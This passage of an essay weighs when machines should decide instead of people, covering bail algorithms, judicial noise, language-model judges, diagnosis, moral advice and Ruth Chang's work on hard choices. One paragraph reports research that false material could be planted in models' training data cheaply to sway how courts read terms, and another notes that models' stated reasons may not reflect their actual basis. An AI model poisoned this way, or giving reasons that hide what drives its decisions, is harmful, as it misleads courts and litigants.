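Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed that even a crude formula can compete with experts. A linear model multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reported that models with cruder weights, including equal ones, also tended to predict better than experts. For example, a university could rank applicants for a degree by putting their test scores and grades on a common scale and adding them. Experts still have to say which facts matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but after that the exact weights make surprisingly little difference.

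Dawes also discussed models of the experts themselves. A researcher fits a formula to an expert's past decisions, so that it weighs the facts as she does, and then uses it to decide new cases. The formula often does better than the expert because it applies her policy more consistently. This result is awkward for people who think wisdom has to come from wise people, because the formula is more reliable than the expert even though all its wisdom came from her.

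*Psychological AI* describes a modern relative of these models for predicting whether a defendant will appear in court. The method selects a few informative facts, fits a regression to them and rounds the weights, giving up precision to predict better. The article contrasts it with COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 undisclosed variables and that courts have consulted for over a million defendants. If a simple sum does as well as COMPAS, a court could use a formula that isn't secret, and a defendant could check her own score.

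Whether COMPAS predicts better than ordinary people is less clear than Meehl's record would suggest. In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed who would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* gives their average accuracy as 62 per cent, against 65 per cent for COMPAS, and reports a repeat of the experiment with much the same result. Participants were told after each guess whether they were right. When the researchers withheld that feedback, the algorithms predicted better than people, as they also did when both had more facts to use. Judges work in conditions more like these, because they handle long files and seldom find out promptly how a defendant behaved.

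### Judges and bail

Judges in the United States decide millions of times a year whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to make this prediction and tested whether it could have improved on the judges' decisions.

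Comparing the algorithm with judges is harder than it looks because the judges' decisions determined which outcomes were recorded. The records show whether released defendants went on to commit crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. When the algorithm would have released someone a judge jailed, there is therefore no way to tell from the records whether it would have been right.

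Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest to jail and compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 the strict judge released. Both groups are the same size and came from similar defendants, so a lower crime rate in the first means that the algorithm chose the 10 extra defendants to jail better than the strict judge did.

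In one simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Mullainathan, one of the economists behind the study, has said the underlying problem is that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

The figure for reducing the jail population is less certain than the other, because it depends on releasing people whom judges had jailed, and nobody observed how those people would have behaved. Perhaps the judges saw something in the courtroom that the data left out, such as a defendant who was plainly drunk or a family who had promised to bring him back. The economists used several strategies to allow for this, but the result is still an estimate. Both figures also come from simulations in which the algorithm's choices took effect automatically,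 whereas a judge in a real court could ignore them.

Even if the true reduction in jailing were only a quarter of the estimate, about one in ten of the people now in jail awaiting trial could be at home. Anyone who wants judges to go on deciding bail unaided has to justify keeping those people in jail.

### What counts as a mistake

An algorithm can look better than a judge because the judge had a different goal. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may care most about violent crime or racial inequity, and that an algorithm that reduces overall crime could do worse on either. But they found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

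That is a good answer for the aims they could measure. But a judge may also hesitate to jail a woman who would lose her job or her children, even if she is likely to miss her court date. If the judge released her, a record of crimes would not show that this was a good decision, and the judge would simply appear to have released a risky defendant.

The difficulty also affects the examples from which a machine learns. *Judging facts, judging norms* reports that people label the same thing differently when asked a factual question than when asked if someone has broken a rule. A labeller asked "Did this patient have physiotherapy?" may say no, but hesitate when asked if she broke the rule that physiotherapy comes before surgery, because there was none within three hours of her home. Developers often use factual labels, which are easier to get, to train models that pass judgement. The researchers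 found that these models reach significantly different verdicts from models trained on people's judgements about the rule. They cite courts' use of reoffending predictions in bail and sentencing decisions as one practice that treats a factual prediction as enough.

Past data can also reflect past injustice. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 young men, 40 of whom break the law. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but they arrest only a quarter of those in the second. The records show 20 offenders in the first neighbourhood and 10 in the second, so an algorithm trained on them will rate men from the first as twice as dangerous. It will even appear accurate when tested against new arrests, provided the police keep patrolling as before. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

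Defenders of algorithms can fairly reply that judges read the same arrest records. A judge who knows about the patrols can allow for them, but so can a statistician, and her correction will apply to every defendant, not only those who come before a well-informed judge. The objection is therefore strongest when officials' past behaviour determines both what the machine learns and how its makers score it. It has less force when somebody records the outcome independently. For example, it is fairly easy to establish whether a defendant appeared in court, though it may be harder to establish why he didn't.

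### Disagreement among human judges

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, but people's errors also scatter in different directions. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about this second kind of error. Two judges may treat the same kind of defendant very differently for reasons unrelated to anything the defendant did, and Mullainathan notes that a single judge also varies from day to day.

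*Noise* relies on a standard result in statistics. If researchers square the size of each error and take the average, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, a measure of how widely they scatter. Reducing noise therefore reduces error even when nobody knows how large the bias is. Institutions can also measure noise without knowing the right answers, by giving several people the same case and comparing what they do. This is a strong argument for machines in fields where correct answers are unavailable, since a fixed formula returns the same result whenever it gets the same facts. Australia's government reasoned in this way when it stopped assessors from changing the results of its home-care algorithm.

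*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) applies similar reasoning to criminal sentencing. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the paper uses the judges' average as a benchmark. Every language model tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper infers that the models are closer to any plausible right answer and can sentence more accurately than judges.

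The inference does not hold in general, because a model can be closer to the average sentence than judges typically are and still be further from the right one. Suppose three judges give sentences of two, four and six years for the same crime, and a model gives five. The model is one year from the average of four, closer than the judges typically are. But if two years is the right sentence, the judges miss it by two years on average and the model misses it by three. Staying near the average protects a defendant from an eccentric judge, but in this case it also denies her the lenient sentence that was right. The study gives good evidence that models would make sentences more alike, but much weaker evidence that they would make them more just.

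Language models also add noise, because different models disagree. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 pieces of advice from five models on a classic question in contract law, whether someone should break a contract when a better opportunity arises if the other party can receive full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. If a machine decided her case, a litigant's outcome would depend on which model the court had bought, just as it now depends on which judge she gets.

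If every court used the same model, that lottery would end, but disagreement between judges would no longer help expose errors. When judges in neighbouring courts decide the same question differently, lawyers notice, and a higher court can step in. A single model that is wrong about a question gives the same wrong answer everywhere, and people may mistake its consistency for correctness.

### Robot judges

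Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, argued in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that people should evaluate a judge by the output, not by how the judge produced it. He proposed a test in which a program and several human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts rates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. If the panel finds the program's opinions at least as persuasive as the average judge's, the program passes, and in his view people should not reject it for lacking a human mind.

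Volokh chose persuasion instead of correctness as the test because lawyers have no answer key. They already assess human judges by whether the reasoning in their opinions is convincing. He suggested trying the idea first in arbitration, where the parties choose who will settle their dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI-driven platform, and such systems could make decisions much cheaper and faster.

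OpenAI has tried something like Volokh's test on other professions. Its GDPval benchmark consists of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience graded the results blind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the graders rated the best model of 2025 as good as or better than the human experts in just under half the tasks. It adds that the graders did not agree closely with one another, a problem that a panel rating judges would also face.

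The greatest weakness of a persuasion test is that written reasons can omit what influenced the decision, as an experiment had shown before Volokh proposed the test. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a real war crimes case. They varied between judges which way a weak precedent pointed and some legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, whereas the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

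A panel reading those opinions could not have discovered what influenced the judges, and it would have the same problem with a program, which might write excellent opinions that left out the real basis for its decisions. Volokh's test would therefore need a second part, in which researchers change a fact that should not matter and see whether the decision changes. This is easy with software, which can decide thousands of versions of a case, but few judges would tolerate it.

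### Language models on the bench

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran a test of this kind by giving the war crimes case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, the opposite of what happened with the judges. Law students in the experiment had decided the same way as the model. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

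A second comparison used a case about a car accident. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Some judges had to apply a firm rule, and others a flexible standard. The experiment gave at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. Posner and his collaborator then gave the problem to language models, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time.

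The machines appeared to win both contests, but a model that follows the law more closely is a better judge only if judging consists of following the law. Posner and Saran say the answer may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about law that scholars have debated for centuries. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner pointed out that the models decided like students and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The same doubt applies to the car accident, where the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, even though a flexible standard exists so that judges can use their discretion.

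Posner's point has a long history. Socrates' friend who goes mad and wants his weapon back is entitled to it under the rules, but a sympathetic judge would see why he should not have it. But these experiments are poor evidence that judges notice when a rule should not be followed. Spamann and Kloehn chose characteristics that had no legal relevance, and a judge who goes easier on a likeable war criminal may be showing favouritism. The effect may not even be typical of judges, since Klerman and Spamann found no sign of sympathy in the larger experiment. To show that judges notice what machines miss, researchers would need cases where people agree beforehand that the rule gives a bad result, and neither experiment set out to provide one.

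According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also doubts that models can replace judges, partly because the reasons models give may not be what drives their decisions. The war crimes experiment makes it hard to hold this against machines in particular. His other main reason is better. Judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond, directly or indirectly, to political and social pressure. A model learns from published opinions, which record the official account of how courts decide, so it may reproduce the way judges write but not the constraints they work under.

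Some judges want a more modest kind of help. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The argument for doing so, which Pruss and Allen summarise and reject in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, is that a model provides evidence of how people use words and leaves less to a judge's own preferences. At a discussion covered in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, one speaker objected that a model's design involves too many random and arbitrary choices for it to stand in for an ordinary reader. She also cited research by computer scientists at Google suggesting that someone could plant false material in models' training data for as little as $60. If an insurer could change how a model interprets "landscaping" in this way, it might influence the rulings of courts that consult the model.

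### Doctors and diagnosis

The argument for deferring to machines should fit medicine better than law, because a diagnosis often has a right answer that later tests confirm. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nori and colleagues tested a system built from several AI models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system diagnosed between 80 and 85.5 per cent of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent.

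The 60-point gap is not decisive, because the test did not resemble a doctor's ordinary work. The journal's cases are extreme by design. The physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them search for information or consult colleagues, as any sensible generalist would with a baffling patient. The study is also a preprint from a company that sells AI. It supports using such a system to suggest diagnoses in puzzling cases, but provides little evidence about whether the system would do better than a family doctor at treating routine complaints such as sore throats.

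Diagnosis is also only one part of most medical decisions. A system may correctly diagnose a woman with osteoarthritis, but whether she should have surgery depends on how much pain she will tolerate to avoid it, and no later test will show whether she chose correctly.

Margondai and colleagues think experts are still ahead in another respect, because they usually know where their competence ends, while language models have tended to express high confidence whether or not they are right. Most of the measurements behind this claim date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. Models are improving so quickly that any fixed verdict is risky. On one set of graduate-level science questions, specialists scored 65 per cent in late 2023 and the best model scored 39, but models overtook the specialists within about a year. A hospital that reserves a task for doctors because they are more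 accurate should therefore say in advance what result would change its policy.

### Moral advice

People already let others settle moral questions for them. Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?* gives a first-person account of doing so deliberately. The writer has no time to research the ethics of his diet, fair trade and everything else he affects, so he relies on people who have thought harder about these subjects, as he relies on a mechanic to fix his car. He chooses people whose outlook resembles his own and occasionally checks their reasoning. He asks why he shouldn't trust a machine if it gave better answers than they do.

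Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed such a machine in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They began with the philosopher Roderick Firth's idea of an ideal observer, who knows all the relevant facts, can imagine everyone's position and has no favourites. No person comes close to this, but software could gather more facts than a person and apply principles more consistently. They suggested that it should take a user's own moral principles, work out what they imply in her situation and advise her accordingly. She would be free to ignore the advice.

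This partly solves the problem of the contested target, because each user sets her own. Someone who wants her shopping to cause as little animal suffering as possible may be badly wrong about which eggs to buy, and the adviser could correct her without questioning her values. But it would also help someone with cruel principles act on them effectively. Designers could forbid that, but they would then be supplying some of the morality themselves. The adviser is also least helpful when people's principles conflict or they do not know what their principles are, which is when they most want advice.

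Language models now give moral advice that people rate highly. For *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-4o for advice on readers' dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans who compared the model's answers with Appiah's rated the model's as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

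High ratings show that readers liked the advice, but the advice could still be wrong. Readers may like an answer because it is fluent or because it tells them what they already thought. This problem is especially serious for the case for an artificial adviser, because that case starts from the claim that people's moral judgement is unreliable. Anyone who believes that claim cannot rely on the same people's ratings to show that the adviser is good. Better evidence would come from the parts of moral advice that researchers can check, such as whether the facts are correct and whether the model gives the same answer when the two sides of a quarrel swap places.

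The Practical Ethics essay raises a different worry, which would remain even if a machine were right 99.99 per cent of the time. According to the essay, the people we rely on may be wrong one time in ten, but there is a limit to how wrong a sensible person will be. Machines can fail in stranger ways, as when two pricing programs responded to each other until a book about flies cost $23 million. By a rough calculation from these figures, the machine would make a thousandth as many mistakes as a person, but it would still do more harm overall if its average mistake were more than a thousand times as bad.

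A reader of the essay objected that people can be spiteful and contrary, and that history gives little reason to trust them with moral decisions either. That is true of humanity, but an institution can limit what any one official can do. A clinician who misunderstands a rule about knees affects the patients whose files she sees before someone corrects her. If software that handles every request in six states has the same error, it can refuse thousands of operations while the first patient is appealing.

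## The case for dividing the work: machines predict, people settle hard choices

Even a perfect diagnosis cannot settle whether a patient should have a knee operation. Some writers therefore want machines to predict and people to decide what the predictions leave open, but it is hard to say where one job ends and the other begins.

### Predictions and payoffs

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat recent advances in AI as improvements in prediction. In an early draft of *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), they use "judgment" to mean the process of determining payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Their model has a risky action, whose payoff depends on the outcome, and a safe action, whose payoff is always the same.

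Suppose the operation is the risky action and physiotherapy is the safe one. A patient values a successful operation at 10, a failed one at −5 and physiotherapy at 2. If p is the probability of success, she should choose surgery when

10p − 5(1 − p) > 2

which is true when p is above about 0.47. A second patient lives alone and would find a failed operation much harder to cope with, so she values it at −20. She should choose surgery only if p is above about 0.73. If the software predicts a 60 per cent chance of success for both women, the first should have the operation and the second should not. Better software could improve the 60 per cent figure, but it would still need the patients to supply the −5 and the −20.

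Better predictions also change what people are willing to try. If a new scan showed that the second patient's chance of success was 80 per cent, she would switch from the safe option to the gamble. The published version of the paper (2019) finds that prediction allows riskier decisions and could make outcomes more variable.

The economists leave open whether people will always do the judging. In the 2018 version, Agrawal and colleagues say that people exercise judgement when nobody can write the objective in code. They find that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less, and that people will hand over some decisions that human input would have improved. Handing these over may sometimes be reasonable, since judgement takes effort in their model.

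In *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) draws a similar line between questions of fact and conflicts of value. He says anyone would want the more accurate reader of a cancer test, human or not, but he thinks immigration policy has no single right answer, because it depends on what a society values. People might set the rules, while machines apply them and send the hard cases back. Schneier expects the best AI eventually to beat people on factual questions, even people assisted by AI, so his case for leaving value questions to people does not depend on their being better at predicting.

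### Choosing what to predict

Facts and values are hard to keep apart because somebody has to choose which fact to predict. American health insurers and hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients and treat them before their care became expensive. The algorithm they used predicted each patient's medical costs. Suppose two women are equally ill, but one sees specialists and her care costs $10,000 a year, while the other has no referral and her care costs $4,000. An accurate prediction of costs will rank the first woman far above the second.

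Something like this happened to Black patients, who tended to receive less care than white patients unless they were much sicker. Chang (2025) recounts in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, that researchers found the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified. Predicting costs more accurately would not have helped, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

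Agrawal and his colleagues could reply that choosing the target is part of judgement and so belongs to people. That seems right, but then judgement comes before the prediction as well as after it. A doctor who receives a risk score at the end of the process may not know that it measures spending. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more generally that human and machine decision-making do not combine easily, and that the differences between them are greatest when a decision requires a value judgement.

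Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that AI designers systematically make the mistake of replacing a goal that involves values, such as finding the best candidate for a job, with something measurable, such as resemblance to people the company has already hired. She argues that no such proxy works across a wide range of circumstances. She proposes that machines work instead with evaluative facts, such as that a candidate is a productive worker, drawn mainly from the judgements of reliable people. She would also replace large general models with small ones, each for situations in which the same values matter, so a factory and a university would need different hiring models.

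The philosophers Arto Laitinen and Otto Sahlgren agree that machines need information about values. In *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, they point out that measurable differences are a poor guide to differences in value. A first car may transform someone's life, while a tenth car hardly matters. But a model that relies on people's evaluations will also learn their biases.

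### Neither better, worse nor equal

Even a machine with perfect information about values would face a further problem, according to Chang, because some choices have no best answer and are not ties either. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates her view with someone choosing between work as an accountant and work as a musician. Accountancy offers more financial security and music more artistic pleasure, and she cannot say that either job is better overall. Philosophers call the reasoning that follows the small-improvement argument:

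1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the music job.
2. The accounting job with an extra $500 a year is better than the original accounting job.
3. The accounting job with the extra $500 is still not better than the music job.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. Therefore, the two original jobs are not equally good.

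Chang thinks the two jobs can still be compared. In an example that Laitinen and Sahlgren discuss, it seems hard to compare Michelangelo with Mozart for creativity, but Michelangelo was clearly more creative than a hopeless composer, so sculptors and composers can be compared. The accounting job is likewise better than a music job that pays nothing and consists of playing one jingle all day. If that music job improved little by little until it became the good one, it would be strange if one small improvement made it impossible to compare with the accounting job. The argument depends on the assumption that no small improvement could do this, which a determined sceptic could deny.

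Chang concludes that two options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Options on a par are very different in kind, and each is better in some respects, but overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. A large improvement to one option can still make it better overall. For example, the accounting job might be clearly better than the music job if it took only ten hours a week. Chang calls choices between options on a par hard choices, and they need not be momentous or painful.

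A choice between things that share no unit of measurement is not necessarily hard. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) notes that no unit measures both the enjoyment of watching television and that of falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them.

### Tossing a coin

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang thinks people may toss a coin when facing most kinds of difficulty in deciding. Someone who is uncertain about their options is like a person choosing between two closed boxes, and may pick either. If the options cannot be compared, reason gives no guidance on which to choose, so they may again pick at random. If the difficulty comes from a vague word, they may arbitrarily adopt one precise meaning. But Chang holds that in a hard choice, how the options compare never makes it permissible to toss a coin, although someone in a hurry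 might have a separate reason to do so.

A person can instead commit or drift. Committing means putting oneself behind some feature of an option, which, according to Chang, creates a reason that did not exist before. A woman who commits to music has more reason to practise in the evenings and less reason to be tempted by a slightly better offer from an accountancy firm. If she drifts into music, she takes the same job for the same attractions but remains as open to the offer as before.

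In her workshop draft, Chang says it would be wrong to decide a child's foster care placement by tossing a coin. Most people would agree, but they would also object if a judge tossed a coin because he was uncertain which home was better, even though Chang says a coin toss is permissible under uncertainty. She can answer that judges have a separate duty not to decide arbitrarily, but that duty could also explain what is wrong with the coin toss when the homes are on a par. In that case, the example does not show that hard choices are special.

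Choices about one's own life are a better test, and opinions on them differ. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Kangyu Wang (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, agrees that a coin toss would be unfitting for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. But Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if they are what Wang calls incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

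### Why one score cannot represent parity

Engineers usually train a machine-learning system to raise or lower a single number that measures its performance. Goodman argues that no such number can represent a hard choice. Suppose a careers program gives the music job a score of 70. The accounting job is neither better nor worse, so it must also score 70. An extra $500 improves the accounting job and raises its score to, say, 70.1. The program now ranks it above the music job, which contradicts the third step of the argument. Choosing other scores would not help, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

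The data that engineers use to teach machines about human values have the same gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who compare two options to produce these data generally have to say which they prefer and can't answer that the two are incomparable. Allowing that answer might not be enough. Wang doubts that most people could reliably tell incommensurable options from options about which they are indifferent or unsure.

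Watching what people do has a similar limitation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that machines start out uncertain about human values and learn them by observing human choices. But a woman who takes the music job may have thought it better, picked it at random or committed herself to it, and a machine would observe the same choice in all three cases. Goodman adds that if commitment creates reasons, some of her values did not exist until she chose, so the machine could not have discovered them beforehand.

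### The Parity Framework

Most decision-making software can recommend one option, recommend the other or declare a tie. Chang's proposal, the Parity Framework, adds a fourth answer, "hard choice". In her main example, a company is choosing between two leading candidates for a job. Arun is highly productive but poor at solving problems and not much of a team player. Bing is less productive but a creative problem-solver who works very well with others. The machine finds the two on a par and sends both files to the hiring committee.

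This is deferral for an unusual reason. Some algorithms learn to pass a case to a person when they are likely to get it wrong themselves, but Chang's machine would do so even if it had every fact right.

Suppose the committee discusses the two candidates and commits the firm to productivity. It tells the machine, which gives productivity just enough extra importance to rank Arun above Bing while keeping the other rankings it has already produced. If a later applicant, Charlie, is slightly more productive than another, Delicia, the machine may now rank him first, although it would previously have classed the choice as hard. The committee could instead drift, choosing Arun without committing the firm to productivity. The machine would then record that he was preferred but keep treating such pairs as hard.

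Chang insists that the commitment must be real. Even if a machine could predict with perfect accuracy what the committee would commit to, it could not act on the prediction alone, because in her view the added value does not exist until the committee commits. If the committee lied about having committed, the machine would stop flagging some choices that were still hard by the committee's own values.

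The proposal casts doubt on part of the argument for letting machines decide. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat unwanted variation between judges as error. Chang replies that two foster homes may be on a par, in which case judges who choose differently need not be mistaken. She is right that the formula for average squared error assumes a correct answer for each case. But variation can be unfair even when nobody is mistaken. A defendant has reason to complain if she serves two extra years because her judge is committed to deterrence, while the judge next door is committed to mercy.

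Unlike someone who commits her own life to music, a judge who commits to deterrence shapes somebody else's. The framework therefore needs an account of who is entitled to commit. If a knee operation and physiotherapy are on a par, the natural person to commit is the patient, not the clinician who reviews her request.

When a choice affects many people, the answer is less clear. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reinterprets Chang's idea for groups with a stake in an AI system and argues that hard choices in developing the system call for deliberation about values. Chang agrees that democratic deliberation suits options on a par, but she thinks the paper treats hard choices as a kind of vagueness. If vagueness were the only problem, she objects, a coin toss would work as well as a debate.

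### Is parity a hard limit on AI?

Chang wants machines that recognise hard choices. Goodman goes further and argues that parity puts some choices permanently beyond AI. Machine learning needs an objective expressed as a single number, and hard choices cannot be put in that form. Resolving them also requires an agent who can create reasons by committing, which he thinks only people can do.

Goodman's main example is fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. A perfect test would recommend those 70 people. It would treat qualified men and women alike, but recommend men two and a half times as often. To recommend 35 of each, it would have to reject 15 qualified men and recommend 15 unqualified women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and many conflict in this way. Goodman holds that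 some of these definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one before a machine can apply it.

The definitions do conflict, but that does not show they are on a par, because one might be better than another for a particular purpose. If women lack qualifications because a college refused to admit them, that may be a strong reason to prefer equal numbers of men and women in a training scheme, but a weak reason to prefer them when hiring surgeons. People can disagree for a long time about which definition is better even when the alternatives are not on a par.

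It also does not follow that a machine cannot make the choice. Goodman calls delegating such decisions to AI "not only impossible, it is unconscionable", but if it were impossible, there would be no need for a moral objection. Kozlovski argues more carefully that it would be easy to write an algorithm that tells people what to do in a hard choice, but that those who obeyed it would give up the chance to shape who they are. That reason not to delegate would hold however capable machines became.

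### Can a machine notice that a choice is hard?

Wang thinks both Chang and Goodman say too little about how AI systems work. Wang argues that systems pursuing several objectives at once cannot, as currently designed, identify incommensurable options.

Some of these systems add the objectives together. A self-driving car's planner typically weights safety, comfort, progress and energy use, and picks the route with the best total. Since the total is a single number, it cannot represent parity. Other systems use Pareto optimisation, which discards any option that another option beats on one objective without being worse on the rest. In one study, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers, plotted the ones that passed this test, and left the final choice to policymakers.

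The choice between surviving options is not always hard. Suppose one policy prevents a hundred more deaths a year than another but makes the average journey a minute longer. Both survive because each is better in one respect, but nobody should find the choice hard. Options that are exactly equal overall can also survive together. Measuring a system's uncertainty would not identify the hard choices either, since a system can be uncertain because it lacks information or because the options are equally good.

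Language models are a more awkward case, because they can readily generate explanations of why a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of someone making a decision, and that the holiday is not one of its own objectives. That may be so, but an adviser can recognise that her client faces a hard choice without wanting a holiday herself. Chang's framework depends on whether a model flags the right cases. Wang's better argument is that there is little data from which a model could learn to do this reliably.

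Wang suggests a possible solution, based on the idea that options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. A machine could contain several scoring models with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard whenever the models rank different options first. Suppose Arun scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, while Bing scores 5 and 8. Arun ranks first if productivity has slightly more weight than teamwork, and Bing ranks first if it has slightly less, so the machine would treat the choice between them as hard.

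| Candidate | Total if teamwork counts for 60% | Total if productivity counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Arun | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Arun, if he scored 4.5 for teamwork | 6.3 | 7.2 |
| Arun, if he scored 6 for teamwork | 7.2 | 7.8 |

The models rank Arun and Bing differently, and still do if Arun becomes slightly better at teamwork. If he becomes much better, both models rank him first. The machine therefore reproduces the pattern in the small-improvement argument, even though each model inside it uses an ordinary score. Goodman's argument rules out using a single score but not several.

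The same example eases a worry that Laitinen and Sahlgren raise about parity. Bing is on a par with both Arun and a slightly improved Arun, but the improved Arun is better than the original. Laitinen and Sahlgren infer that engineers would need data about every pair of options, or 499,500 pairs for 1,000 applicants. With several scoring models, the machine only has to score each applicant a few times.

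Somebody would still have to decide which weights are permissible, which is itself a value judgement and may be a hard one. If the range is too narrow, the machine will hardly ever classify a choice as hard, and if it is too wide, the machine will send almost everything to the committee.

### When nobody can step in

Chang's framework needs a person who is available and has time to think. A self-driving car that handed control to its driver at every hard choice would defeat its purpose and could cause accidents. Wang expects similar trouble in automated trading, healthcare and war, and concludes that returning hard choices to people makes most sense where those choices arise slowly and rarely. Chang accepts that her approach may make AI too inefficient for some uses, but she sees this as a sign that AI is unsuited to fields full of hard choices. She also suggests that designers could let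 machines skip hard cases that make no significant difference.

Laitinen and Sahlgren doubt that designers can settle hard choices in advance. If a designer programs a delivery robot always to prefer one kind of route, the robot no longer treats the original choice as hard, but it may face a new hard choice when the other route improves slightly. They also question whether designers have the authority to commit on behalf of the people the robot serves. A robot could stop and phone its user, but it would then be less autonomous. They think it worth considering whether a robot should treat both options as good enough and choose between them at random.

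A machine could also try to resolve the choice itself. Wang argues that it would have to change its own objectives through something like deliberation, which no known technology lets it do as people do. Engineers might not want to build such a machine anyway, because it may adopt objectives that nobody wants.

Wang also asks why machines should have to recognise hard choices at all, since people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot. In *Ruth Chang*, an article in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, an interviewer similarly asks Chang how much harm AI can do if it goes wrong only in hard cases, where either option is acceptable. Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be good, but the child would not be living a life of her own. This answer is persuasive for careers and marriages. Hardly anyone expresses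 who they are through their choice of lane, so it is much less persuasive for a car choosing between two equally safe lanes.

### Ignorance or vagueness?

Some philosophers accept that people find these choices hard but deny that parity explains it. One alternative explanation is that people don't know which option is better. Suppose the music job is better by the equivalent of $3,000 a year, but the woman choosing cannot tell. An extra $500 for the accounting job would not help her decide, so she would behave as the small-improvement argument describes even though the music job is better.

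Chang replies with cases in which the chooser already knows everything relevant. Someone who has just tasted two teas knows how each tastes to her now. She may judge that neither tastes better, and that slightly improving one would not make it taste better than the other. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a similar example from a talk Chang gave in 2025, a choice between cereal and a doughnut. Chang admits that such cases are trivial, and people may be less certain of their own tastes than she supposes. Still, Wang reports that only a minority of philosophers in this field think ignorance always explains why a choice is hard.

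John Broome, another philosopher, suggests that the difficulty comes from vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren describe his example, which compares Stonehenge with a series of churches, each slightly more impressive than the last. The plainest churches are less impressive than Stonehenge and the grandest are more impressive, but in between is a zone where it is indeterminate which is more impressive. A slightly improved church may still fall in that zone, so vagueness can also explain the small-improvement argument. Chang objects that it is acceptable to settle a vague question by stipulation, as when people decide what counts as a bus, but not to settle a child's future that way. As with her argument about coins, though, the duties of those who decide about children could explain the difference.

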